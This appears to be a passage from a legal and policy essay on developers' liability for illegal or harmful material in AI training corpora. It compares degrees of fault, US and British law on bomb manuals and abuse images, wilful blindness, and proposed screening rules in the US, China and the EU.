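Lawyers distinguish several degrees of fault. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, which many US states have drawn on, has four.

| Degree | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The person wants the thing or the result | A developer picks a forum because it is abusive |
| Knowledge | The person is aware of a fact, or practically certain of it | A developer reads a report naming harmful files and keeps them |
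| Recklessness | The person knows of a serious, unjustified risk and ignores it | A developer trains on a source after a warning, without checking |
| Negligence | The person should have seen the risk but didn't | A developer never considers that images from adult sites need a scan |

The deliberate route mostly corresponds to intent. The known route corresponds to knowledge only if the developer could have pointed to the files. A developer that has only heard that a source contains a lot of pornography is closer to reckless about any particular page. The inadvertent route includes both negligent developers and developers who took reasonable care but were unlucky. The law usually treats these two groups very differently.

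The culturally disputed route doesn't describe a degree of fault. If the relevant law bans the material, a sincere belief that it was legal is rarely a defence, because ignorance of the law is seldom an excuse.

Deliberately including lawful toxic text in training data doesn't usually create legal liability, although Miyashita says that deliberate inclusion "implies legal liability". Meta, for example, said publicly that it had kept hate speech in Llama 2's training data. The First Amendment generally protects such text in the United States, and keeping it in a corpus wouldn't normally be a crime in Britain either. A developer may still be liable for copying the text without permission, or for what the finished model does, for instance if its output defames someone, but neither liability depends on whether the text was toxic.

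For the known route, "accountability failure" is too mild a description when the material itself is illegal. A developer that knows it has an abuse image and does nothing can be as guilty of possession as one that wanted it. Judges may consider motive in sentencing, but the offence is the same. The most important division for possession is therefore between knowing and not knowing, and Miyashita switches from liability to mere accountability too early, at the known route instead of the inadvertent one.

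### One file under all four routes

Suppose a company keeps copies of its corpus on servers in the United States and Britain, and finds a manual for making bombs at home in it.

American federal law makes it a crime to distribute such instructions if the distributor intends them to help commit a violent crime, or knows that the recipient plans to use them for one. Merely having the manual isn't an offence under that rule. Section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 is much stricter, making it an offence to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, even if the holder has no terrorist purpose. A person with a reasonable excuse has a defence. Since 2019 the act has given examples of such excuses, including academic research and cases where the person didn't know, and had no reason to believe, that the document contained such information.

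| Route | What happened | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | The company kept the manual to train a filter that recognises bomb instructions | No offence without a criminal purpose or knowledge of one | An offence unless the filter is a reasonable excuse, which a court might accept |
| Known | A reviewer reported the manual and managers put off removing it | The same | Probably an offence, since delay is a poor excuse |
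| Inadvertent | Nobody knew it was there | The same | A good defence, unless the company had reason to expect such manuals in that source |
| Disputed | The company considered it harmless chemistry | The same | The company's opinion doesn't settle whether the manual would be useful to a terrorist |

The route makes no legal difference in the United States. It matters a great deal in Britain, where the company that kept the manual on purpose has a better case than the one that knew about it and did nothing, because only the first can give a reason for keeping it. Miyashita's scheme doesn't predict this order.

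Useful evidence for the company's staff would be a dated note explaining why they kept the manual, who could open it and when they would delete it. The note would also show that they knew they had the manual, so a company with a bad reason for keeping it might prefer not to write one.

If the company offered its model to the public in China, by contrast, one manual in 4,000 samples wouldn't make the corpus fail. Inspectors might care more about whether the company could show where the manual came from and that it had run its filters.

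If the file were a photograph of child sexual abuse instead, the American column would be completely different. Including it deliberately or knowingly would be a crime. Including it inadvertently would not be, as long as the company acted properly once it found out. A defense based on cultural differences would fail.

### Why a developer might prefer not to look

These rules give American developers an incentive not to scan their images. A provider that doesn't scan has no actual knowledge of illegal material, so it has nothing to report and can't easily be guilty of knowing possession. A provider that scans must review the matches, report the real ones and keep the reported material secure for a year. It may also attract news coverage like Amazon's. Victims can also sue over possession, and can choose fixed damages of $150,000 instead of proving a loss.

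Courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the US Supreme Court held that people are wilfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A developer that switched off a scanner after the first few matches would fit this description well, but one that never bought a scanner might not, because the court held that recklessness and negligence weren't enough.

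The Supreme Court's test also doesn't settle whether a developer would have to believe that a particular file is illegal, or whether being nearly certain that the training set contains some illegal images would be enough. Since Thiel's audit of LAION-5B, anyone who copies a billion images from the web should expect some abuse images among them. At a rate of one in a million, there would be 1,000.

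The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, write voluntary guidance on screening training data for abuse images. It would also limit the liability of developers who follow the guidance, which would remove a good reason not to scan. A developer could run a weak scan just to get the protection, so the guidance would need to set minimum standards. Protection should also end if the developer finds an image and keeps it.

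A safe harbour still leaves scanning optional. China's rules create a better incentive because they require developers to check their data and count missing records against them. Numerical targets have limits, though. Developers can pass China's 4,000-sample test with 160 bad samples, and regulators may then stop asking about the rest. Copying China's list of prohibited material along with the duty to check would be a mistake, because some of that material is political speech that other countries protect.

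For abuse images, the better rule would require developers to compare every image with a current hash list before training, and would legally protect those who report and delete what they find. The requirement would be fair only if child protection organisations gave small developers access to the lists or checked hashes for them.

Scanning is less useful for lawful but harmful text, because there is no list of known files and people disagree about what belongs on one. The EU could help a lot by adding a line to its template. Developers would state how many documents people had read after filtering, even if that number was zero, what definition of harmful text they used and how many of the documents met it.
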